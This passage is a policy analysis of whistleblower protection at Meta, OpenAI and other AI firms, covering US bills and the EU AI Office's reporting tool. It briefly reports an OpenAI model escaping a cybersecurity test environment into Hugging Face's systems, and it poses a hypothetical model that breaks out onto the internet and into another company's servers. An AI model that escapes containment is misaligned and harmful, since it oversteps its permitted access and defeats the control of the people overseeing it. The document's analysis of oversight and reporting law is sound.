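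Béjar objected to how Meta measured harm. The company reported how much content broke its rules, so its figures left out messages that upset teenagers without breaking any rule. He emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about this gap on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. He said little changed, and two years later he took his account to The Wall Street Journal and then to a Senate judiciary subcommittee, which heard him on 7 November 2023. He asked Congress to make companies survey teenagers regularly and publish the answers.

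Meta could not dismiss him because he had already left, and rules against workplace retaliation offered him little protection. Meta responded that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and that many of its employees worked on their safety. Neither point contradicts the survey, which found that one in eight young teenagers had received sexual advances within a week.

Meta put teenagers on Instagram into restricted accounts in September 2024. Meta was by then under pressure from many sources, including dozens of state lawsuits, so it is unclear how much Béjar influenced the decision. He then tested the new protections with academics and child-safety groups, including Britain's Molly Rose Foundation. In a September 2025 report, they judged 30 of 47 safety tools ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. Because the group used ordinary test accounts,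 a regulator could repeat the tests without internal documents.

When Béjar testified, the DSA already applied to Instagram, but the Commission did not launch its tool until almost six months later, and Ofcom joined the official list seven weeks after his testimony. His choice of Congress is therefore not evidence of whether the European channels appeal to insiders.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the severance agreement

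Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's global policy from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. In April 2024 she filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that Facebook had developed censorship tools to win entry to China and had misled investors about its dealings there. Her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, also accused a senior executive of sexual harassment and claimed that the company could identify teenagers who felt worthless so that advertisers could reach them.

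Meta said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time had found her harassment claims unfounded. It also said its past interest in the Chinese market was public knowledge and that it did not operate its services in China. The last point is true, but her allegation was about what Facebook had been willing to build and what it had told investors and Congress about it.

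Meta could restrict Wynn-Williams without disproving her book because her 2017 severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025, and Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". That September, the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach of the agreement.

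Her protection depended on whom she spoke to. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, but no comparable rule covered interviews about a book. The SEC has announced no action on her complaint.

Most of her material would have been of little use to the European platform regulators. She left the company six years before the DSA applied to it, and neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act punishes conduct from before its duties began. A regulator could have learned from her account what to look for in Facebook's current advertising systems, but somebody still working there would have had to supply the evidence.

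### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents on children's use of the company's virtual-reality products. Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that had represented Haugen, also represented them. The researchers alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects and discouraged or changed studies that might show harm to children. Two of the former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September.

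Their most specific allegation concerned an interview with a family in Germany. A teenage boy said that adults had made sexual advances in virtual reality to his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of what the boy had said.

Meta replied that the researchers had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in this part of its business. It said of the German interview that privacy law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's verified consent. That could explain the loss of the recording, but it explains less well why researchers could not keep an anonymous note that a child had reported sexual advances. The number of studies approved also doesn't show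 what lawyers removed from them.

The law protected these researchers unevenly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers employees who give information to a member of Congress, but only if they reasonably believe it shows fraud on shareholders or a similar offence. Those still at Meta had to rely largely on keeping their names out of the press for protection. The hearing gave supporters of the stalled Kids Online Safety Act new evidence.

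This case had the clearest European connection, but the Commission's tool was still the wrong place to report it. The tool takes reports about very large platforms, and the Commission had designated Facebook and Instagram but not Meta's virtual-reality services. The DSA leaves smaller services to the regulator in the EU country where the company is based, which for Meta is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A researcher would have had to know that an American employee's report about a German child should go to a regulator in Dublin. An insider can more easily work out Ofcom's remit, because the Online Safety Act covers services of any size on which users in Britain can encounter one another's content.

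### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp's security

Attaullah Baig, who became WhatsApp's head of security in 2021, alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He also alleged that hackers took over more than 100,000 accounts a day while the company rejected his fixes. He believed this violated the privacy order Facebook had agreed to with the FTC after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

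Baig told his managers and wrote to Zuckerberg, and in November 2024 he filed a complaint with the SEC. In January 2025 he filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, which handles such claims under Sarbanes-Oxley before they can go to court. Meta dismissed him in February, and he sued in a federal court in California on 8 September. Meta said that he had performed poorly and was now making distorted claims, and that the Labor Department had found no retaliation.

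His evidence resembled Zatko's: both described poor records of who had looked at user data, which could be compared with the requirements of an FTC order. His timing was better because he went to the SEC while he still had his job, so the law covered how Meta treated him afterward. His lawsuit is about that treatment, not user data. If he wins, the court can award him back pay or his old job, but the 1,500 engineers will keep whatever access they have unless the FTC or another regulator steps in.

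In Europe, the natural recipient would have been Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces EU privacy law against Meta. It had already acted on the company's internal security in September 2024, when it fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords unencrypted on internal systems. The commission received 52 potential protected disclosures about other organisations in 2024 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

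### What is known about reports to the European channels

No count of reports through the Commission's DSA tool appears to have been published, and no DSA case is publicly known to have begun with one. The Commission's account of its 2024 enforcement spending mentions the tool only among its IT costs. When the Commission opened an investigation into Facebook and Instagram over children's safety in May 2024, it cited Meta's own risk assessment, the company's replies to its questions, public reports and its own analysis. Insiders may still have come forward, since a regulator that wants to protect a source has good reason not to reveal that it has one.

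The European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025) counts 20 submissions to the competition tool in 2024, its first eight months of operation. The *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) gives no figure for 2025. Some of the 20 submissions may not have come from employees, because ProMarket describes the tool as also serving business users who fear that a platform will exclude or downgrade them if they complain openly.

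National regulators publish more, but their figures are hardly more informative. Ofcom received 77 disclosures in the year to March 2024, of which 37 concerned the post and none concerned online safety. None led it to open an enforcement investigation. However, it had been on the official list for online safety for only the last three months of that year, and the Online Safety Act's main duties were not yet in force. Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures Received in 2024* (2025) records no outside reports, and its *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures Received in 2025* (2026) records three, none of them anonymous. By the end of 2025, the regulator had passed one to another body, was still assessing the other two, and had opened no investigation. It also regulates broadcasters and does not say which industry the reports concerned.

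An established channel can handle far more reports. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, and whistleblowers' information led to direct action 523 times, according to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The FCA oversees many more companies than the platform regulators do, so the totals are not directly comparable. But the figures show that a regulator can publish how often it acts on insiders' information without exposing anyone.

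### Why the known cases went to American recipients

Legal protection explains part of the pattern. American whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports to American authorities about American law, and British and Irish protections do little for someone employed in California. Discussing the Commission's newer tool for the AI Act, Karl Koch, co-author of the guide to AI whistleblowing law, noted that US regulators also accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). The difference in protection is a good reason for an American insider to use the SEC, but a weaker reason to leave out the Commission, because the insider can file with the SEC, keep its protection, and send the same documents to Brussels anonymously.

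The SEC, unlike the European regulators, pays awards to whistleblowers, which may have influenced where Wynn-Williams and Baig took their disclosures. Awards cannot explain testimony to Congress, which pays nothing.

Publicity better explains the Senate witnesses. Béjar wanted a new law, and a televised hearing was a sensible place to ask for one. A confidential report to a regulator would have produced no headlines and perhaps no visible response for years. Publicity explains Baig's case less well, since he spent months on internal and official complaints before his lawsuit made them public.

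Lawyers probably also influenced where the later insiders took their disclosures. Whistleblower Aid had already guided Haugen through the SEC and Senate processes, and American lawyers can advise confidently on American procedures. Haugen testified to both the British and European parliaments in 2021, which suggests that the firm knew about European options, but it may not have known which European regulator handles virtual reality. None of the later insiders has publicly explained why they passed over a particular European channel.

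The mismatch between the evidence and the regulators' remit is easier to establish. Béjar came forward too early to use the new channels, most of Wynn-Williams's evidence predated the laws, the Commission's tool did not cover the virtual-reality services, and Baig's complaint was mainly about data protection. The known cases are also a biased sample, because hearings, books and lawsuits are public, while outsiders would see no trace of a successful anonymous report to the Commission. Any of these insiders, or an unknown colleague, may also have used the European channels.

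## OpenAI's secrecy agreements and the gap in US federal law

Until 2024, OpenAI routinely used the same kind of contract that Meta used against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle more powerful systems responsibly. OpenAI asked him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

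Former employees who signed could not say that the agreement existed, which helps explain why the public heard of it only in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported its terms. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the equity clause embarrassed him and that the company had never used it. The press coverage then led OpenAI to release most former employees from the promise and remove it from its standard exit papers. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

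On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI), while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

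The letter asked AI companies to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It also asked them not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, object that nobody could enforce such commitments without a law behind them. OpenAI's retreat supports their point, since the company dropped its policy within days under pressure and could restore it once the pressure eases.

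### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws since the 1980s, obtained a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the chair of the SEC. According to CITP, the letter alleged that the company's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award.

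Terms like these would violate SEC Rule 21F-17, the 2011 rule that left Wynn-Williams free to complain to the agency despite her severance agreement. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who wants to report to the SEC can violate the rule. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone, and the rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees waive whistleblower awards. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

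This complaint suited the SEC much better than Frances Haugen's had. Her lawyers needed to explain why harm to teenagers mattered to investors, whereas investigators could compare OpenAI's contracts directly with the rule. But the rule protects only communication with the agency. A company can satisfy it by adding a sentence that lets employees report securities violations to the SEC, and still forbid them to tell the Department of Energy that a model gives good advice on nuclear materials.

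OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Grassley's office later said he wrote to Altman about the agreements that summer. The SEC has announced no case, so OpenAI probably changed the contracts because of the publicity rather than the rule.

### Why a warning about a lawful danger had no federal protection

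The employees' letter also raised a gap in the law that better contracts would not have fixed. Congress had protected whistleblowers industry by industry and had never covered AI, and the federal law that protects people who report dangers to the public covers only government employees. Dodd-Frank protected an OpenAI engineer who told the SEC about investor fraud, but no comparable federal statute protected one who told the government that a lawful product might help someone kill thousands of people. California's general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI considers the most important existing protection for employees at the leading AI companies, also requires a violation of the law.

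Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown software flaw, broke out of the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the break-in and warned a government body, because no statute clearly prohibited running a badly contained experiment. After the break-in, the employee could at least have pointed to the laws against hacking.

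Some insiders reported anyway. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the FTC that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, was producing violent pictures. According to Cortese and colleagues, Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. The FTC could pursue deceptive claims about such a product, but it had no whistleblower programme for the engineer or, earlier, for Peiter Zatko.

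### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 as *S. 1792* (2025). It would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report any of these:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

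The bill would protect insiders who turned out to be wrong, provided their belief was reasonable. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, they could report to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believed had the authority to deal with the problem. Disclosures to the press are not protected. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the bill to California's SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while respecting employers' legitimate interests.

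Under the bill, an insider who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The insider would need to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. An insider who won would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the insider into arbitration first. The bill sets a six-year limit for lawsuits, but it takes its Labor Department procedure from an airline safety law that allows 90 days to file a complaint, so an insider who relied on the six-year limit might miss the earlier deadline.

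The bill's weakest piece of drafting is the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that an insider would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The second claim somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill asks only for a reasonable belief. Still, an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the insider was never protected, and an insider deciding whether to report can't know whether that argument would succeed. If Congress deleted the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, the remaining standard would be the one that already protects federal employees.

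This bill would probably protect the engineer whose employer skipped a bioweapons test if she wrote to a federal regulator or a senator, even though no statute required the test. But it would not give the regulator power to demand the company's records, or require anyone to keep her name secret. Her protection would be less certain if she wrote to a state agency, because the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying whether it must be federal. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to expressly name state regulators and attorneys general, and to protect reports of violations of state AI laws, which the bill does not cover.

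### The defence bill and the House draft

S. 1792 has made little progress on its own. As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no action on the bill beyond its referral to the Senate labour committee on the day it was introduced. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

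In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment covers contractors as well as employees, protects reports inside and outside the company, and provides remedies for retaliation. They thought it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But amendments are easy to file, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists at least 90 that senators submitted to the bill on 24 June alone, all held for possible consideration.

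The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later, Tiahrt urged Congress to pass the bill without provisions that would hurt the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Congress had not finished the bill by early December, and it was unclear whether the final text would contain the whistleblower amendment.

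The third proposal is a House draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Protection for employee whistleblowers is a small part of the draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists provisions for transparency, reports of critical safety incidents and independent organisations to verify developers' work. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft also includes civil penalties for breaking key obligations.

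Sayidali and colleagues credit the House draft only "to an extent" with the strengths of the Senate proposals, such as the reasonable-belief test and the ban on forced arbitration. But unlike Grassley's bill, the draft would give AI developers federal safety duties, so insiders would have violations to report and the government would have penalties to impose. In August it was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors had not announced a formal introduction.

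### Whom the bills would miss

Grassley's bill might not have helped Kokotajlo. It protects reports to employers and officials, but he wanted to be free to warn the public. OpenAI also threatened his equity because he would not sign an agreement, not because he had reported anything. Sayidali and colleagues argue more broadly that the bills would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who has already made a protected disclosure, but would do nothing for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. They propose copying the SEC's rule and making the agreement itself a violation.

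The bills also cover only people whom a company pays. Outside researchers do some of the most serious testing of AI models, and they depend on the company for access. For example, a researcher at a nonprofit that tests a new model under an unpaid partnership might discover that the developer left the worst results out of its safety report. Because the researcher is the nonprofit's employee, Grassley's bill would not stop the developer from cutting off access in retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Companies need to be able to remove testers who break the terms of use, but courts could separate honest reasons from pretexts, as they already must when an employer dismisses someone.

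Equity is the remaining gap that Sayidali and colleagues identify. Employees of private AI companies can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so the company keeps leverage over them after they leave. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported pay data for engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The median is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer earning that much lost a year's pay through retaliation, double back pay under the bill would be about $1.1 million if it included equity and about half that if it didn't. Courts would probably order companies to return vested equity, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and a sentence in the bill could settle it.

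Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and let the insider stay in the country while a complaint is pending, because many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer. They want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes an insider within 90 days of a report, as California law does. That presumption could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026. They recommend fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

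The proposal's most ambitious provision would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. In their guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch, who wrote the proposal with two others, advise against attempting this. They are probably right about the politics, because adding the clause now could reduce support for a stalled bill.

### Whether federal law would displace the state channels

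Several proposals in Washington would override, or preempt, state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, but that December President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). In June 2026 the administration was offering Congress several online safety laws, including the stalled Kids Online Safety Act, in exchange for blocking state AI laws, as Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026).

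The House draft, which has the most specific wording, would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. California's general whistleblower statute would almost certainly survive, because it applies to every employer and has no provisions about AI. State protections written for AI companies are more likely to be preempted, though a state could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment and not AI development, and a court might well agree.

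Even then, the state office that receives reports might have little left to enforce. If federal law suspended a state's requirement that AI developers follow their published safety policies, an insider could still report a broken policy, but the state attorney general could no longer sue over it. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups made this argument in a letter to Congress. They support Grassley's bill but oppose giving up state authority in exchange for it, because the dangers insiders report "would no longer be violations of a law".

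Some reports would keep their value. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft largely leaves states their authority over how companies deploy AI and sell it to consumers. A report that a chatbot encourages children to harm themselves could probably still lead to a state lawsuit, but a report about a reckless training run might not. States might or might not keep authority over a company's decision to release a model despite bad test results.

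Preemption could also leave insiders better off if Congress replaced the state rules with stronger federal ones. A Senate draft under negotiation in September 2026 would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). An insider with evidence of a dangerous model would benefit greatly from being able to report it to a government with that power. Grassley's bill would complement such a law because it protects reports of federal violations. Insiders would be worse off if Congress overrode the state rules and put few federal duties in their place. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, so the state channels remained open.

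### What a stock market listing adds

Insiders at private AI companies can already report to the SEC, because the law against deceiving investors also covers private share sales. If a company lists its shares publicly, its insiders have more to report, and the law protects more ways of reporting it.

Anthropic filed in 2026 to go public. A company going public must submit a registration statement describing its business and risks, and must report regularly to investors after listing. An insider can compare what the company tells investors with what it knows internally. For example, Anthropic said in its amended filing of November 2026 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

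Suppose an employee had measurements showing that current models had already crossed the threshold. Without the filing, this would be a dispute about how the company applied its own policy. In a registration statement, the discrepancy could mislead investors if it was large enough to matter to them. People who buy shares in the offering can hold a company liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if nobody intended to deceive them. Proving what executives knew would therefore matter less in a suit by those buyers than in any SEC fraud case against Facebook, where it is a serious obstacle.

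The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would start protecting Anthropic's employees when the registration took effect, not when it was filed. Unlike Dodd-Frank, it would cover employees who first reported a suspected fraud to a manager or a member of Congress. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the act's protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, which could help some paid outside testers. Gitau and colleagues consider the act's remedy, which aims to make the employee whole, broader than the double back pay in Grassley's bill.

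The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints that insiders filed under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to cover subsidiaries in 2010, which matters for AI laboratories such as Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, is listed.

A listing would also weaken the kind of hold OpenAI had over Kokotajlo. Once shares trade publicly and any initial ban on employee sales has ended, people can sell what they own without waiting for the company to arrange it, and a court can look up the price. Employees with unvested shares would still have a lot to lose.

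As with Facebook, though, a danger that the company has honestly described to investors is not a fraud. If the company has told investors that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, an engineer who reports that danger would need a law like Grassley's to protect her. She would also need a regulator with authority over the model to act on her report.

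## The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The Office opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the tool as the first of its kind in the world. AIWI, a nonprofit that puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers, is not a fully independent source, because it had given the Office some advice on the tool's policies.

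For the tool's first eight months, until 2 August 2026, the Office could not fine a developer or order it to change anything, and EU law gave insiders little protection for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

### Making a report

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the tool, as can people connected to certain AI systems that the Office supervises directly. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. AIWI adds suppliers and notes that people working outside the EU can also report. A contractor who tests models for dangerous behaviour can therefore use the tool, even though California's general whistleblower statute does not cover contractors.

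The Office invites information about internal practices that may violate the AI Act, and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". This invitation is broader than both the Office's powers and the legal protection for whistleblowers, which depends on a breach of EU law. An insider who reports a danger that no EU rule covers may get a reply but no action, and may not be protected if their employer finds out.

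Suppose an engineer discovers that her company left a bad test result out of the risk assessment for a model it sells in the EU. She can report this anonymously through the tool, in any official EU language, and attach the test logs and related emails. The Office's staff can then use the tool's secure inbox to ask her what the test measured or who saw the result, and she can answer without giving her name, according to the European Commission.

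According to Pingen, the Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within fourteen whether the matter falls within its authority. It also promises to tell the whistleblower what it has done about the report within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. If a report falls outside the Office's remit, they can refer it to a national authority. AIWI calls the framework promising but says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

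The documents the engineer attaches could still identify her. The Office can lower this risk by using her report to decide what to request from the company. Once it knows the result exists, it can demand the company's test records and build a case on that copy instead of hers. Requesting all the tests of that model would hide her better than requesting one file.

### Two complaint channels that require a name

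The Office also runs two complaint channels, and an insider who chooses one by mistake has to identify herself. One is a general form open to any person or organisation. The other is for "downstream providers", companies that build their products on somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they email a signed form with evidence and an explanation of why they qualify.

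| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint form | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the Office's exclusive authority, but not the duties of general-purpose model providers | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on another company's model | The duties of general-purpose model providers | No |

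The complaint form would not suit the engineer with the missing test result, because it asks for her name and excludes the rules her company may have broken. The downstream channel covers those rules but isn't open to her. It would suit a small company that builds a legal research service on a large developer's model and cannot get the technical information the developer owes it. If an employee of that company learned through work that the developer had hidden a serious incident, the employee could probably use the whistleblower tool instead.

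### What changed on 2 August 2026

In a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission warned when the tool opened that the law did not protect insiders against retaliation if they broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a possible breach of the AI Act. Confidentiality was the main safeguard until August 2026.

However, the EU whistleblower directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security, and the Commission said that some AI-related activities might fall under those headings, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). An employee who reported that a model leaked users' personal data could have relied on the privacy heading. AIWI argued that the whole AI Act is a product safety law, so the directive covered it from the start. This reading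 is doubtful, and few lawyers would have advised an engineer to risk her job on it, because the directive protects reports about the particular laws listed in its annex and the Commission did not share AIWI's view.

Since 2 August 2026, an article of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of AI Act breaches. Six later laws, including the Digital Markets Act, have amended the directive's text, but the AI Act did not. An employee who reads only the directive will therefore find no mention of AI and may wrongly conclude that it doesn't protect people who report AI Act breaches.

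It is less clear whether the directive protects someone who used the tool in the spring and lost their job in the autumn. Protection depends on what the insider believed at the time of the report, when AI Act breaches were mostly outside the directive's scope. An employer could argue that the report never qualified, and the employee could reply that the dismissal happened after the law changed.

### Protection when the recipient is an EU body

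To be protected under *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), an insider must have reasonable grounds to believe, when reporting, that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. The information may consist of reasonable suspicions, and it may concern a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to conceal one. The engineer with the missing test result would therefore keep her protection even if she were mistaken about it, as long as her mistake was reasonable.

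The rest of the directive suits the AI Office less well because it was written mainly for national authorities. Its deadlines for replying to insiders bind an Irish or French regulator but not the Commission. The Office has adopted similar deadlines as its own policy, and AIWI says the Office is the first EU-level body to commit to the directive's standard of confidentiality. These promises are valuable, but an insider whom the Office ignored could not complain that it had broken the directive.

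That standard allows officials to reveal an insider's name in investigations and court cases, but they must normally warn the insider first and explain the reasons in writing. This exception could matter here because a company facing a large fine has a right to defend itself and will want to see the evidence.

The directive requires each member state's law to give people who report to an EU body the same protection from their employers as people who report to a national authority. The AI Office cannot order a company to reinstate a dismissed engineer, so she would have to go to a court or tribunal in the country where she works.

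The directive's shifted burden of proof would help her there only once she had shown that she made a report. An anonymous insider should therefore keep access to the tool's inbox, which may be the best proof that the report was hers. National law must also excuse her for breaking a nondisclosure agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. It need not excuse a crime she committed to get the evidence, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

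Going to the press is riskier. The directive protects insiders who go public after an authority has failed to act in time, but it defines an external report as one made to a national authority, so it is uncertain whether inaction by the AI Office would count. A cautious insider would also send the report to a national authority and wait for both.

The directive's exception for imminent danger would let an engineer avoid the wait, and a company's plan to release a model with a serious flaw might count as such a danger. If she relied on the exception, she would have to convince a judge, possibly years later, that the danger had looked imminent.

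### The same report from Dublin and San Francisco

In a hypothetical case, an American developer sells a model in the EU. During a new round of tests, the model gets onto the internet and into another company's servers. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the developer's managers decide not to report this one. Two engineers upload copies of the same logs to the whistleblower tool. One works for the developer's Irish subsidiary in Dublin, and the other works for the parent company in San Francisco.

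The Office will treat the two reports alike. Both engineers get an anonymous inbox and the same deadlines, and their logs are equally good evidence whichever city they come from. The engineers' situations begin to differ once the developer works out who sent the reports.

The Dublin engineer is in a fairly strong position. The directive covers breaches in any organisation she has contact with through her work, so she can report the parent company even though the subsidiary employs her. If the subsidiary dismisses her, she can take a claim to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes. Ireland's broader disclosure law may have given her some protection even before August 2026.

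The San Francisco engineer has none of these protections. AIWI says the EU's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law, and his falls under California law. California's general statute protects reports about violations of federal, state or local law, which don't include violations of the AI Act. The break-in might also violate American hacking laws, and he could report that violation to an American authority with protection, but the statute might not protect a report to Brussels about the same events.

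Uploading the technical logs to a server in Europe may have given his employer grounds to sue him as well as dismiss him. The US federal immunity for insiders who reveal trade secrets covers reports to American officials and lawyers, but the statute does not mention foreign regulators.

He might get protection from the SEC. If the developer had assured investors that it reports every serious incident, the concealment could be a securities violation, and AIWI says a report to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit the SEC's protection. He would have to file a separate complaint with the SEC, ideally before his employer learned that he had made a report. If the developer had told investors nothing about incidents, his case for protection would be much weaker.

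An anonymous employee of a leading AI company told AIWI in a 2025 survey that they wanted a channel where they could "feel certain that sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". The tool now comes close to offering that certainty to the engineer in Dublin. The engineer in San Francisco would do better to see a lawyer first, report anonymously, and describe the incident without attaching the files. With just the date of the break-in and the name of the company affected, the Office could demand the logs itself.

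### What the Office can do with a report

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

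The risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the Commission announcement reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The engineer's state agency closed the file because no statute required the bioweapons test her employer had skipped. But the AI Office could treat the same logs as evidence that the company had failed to evaluate a serious risk, provided the model was advanced enough and on sale in the EU.

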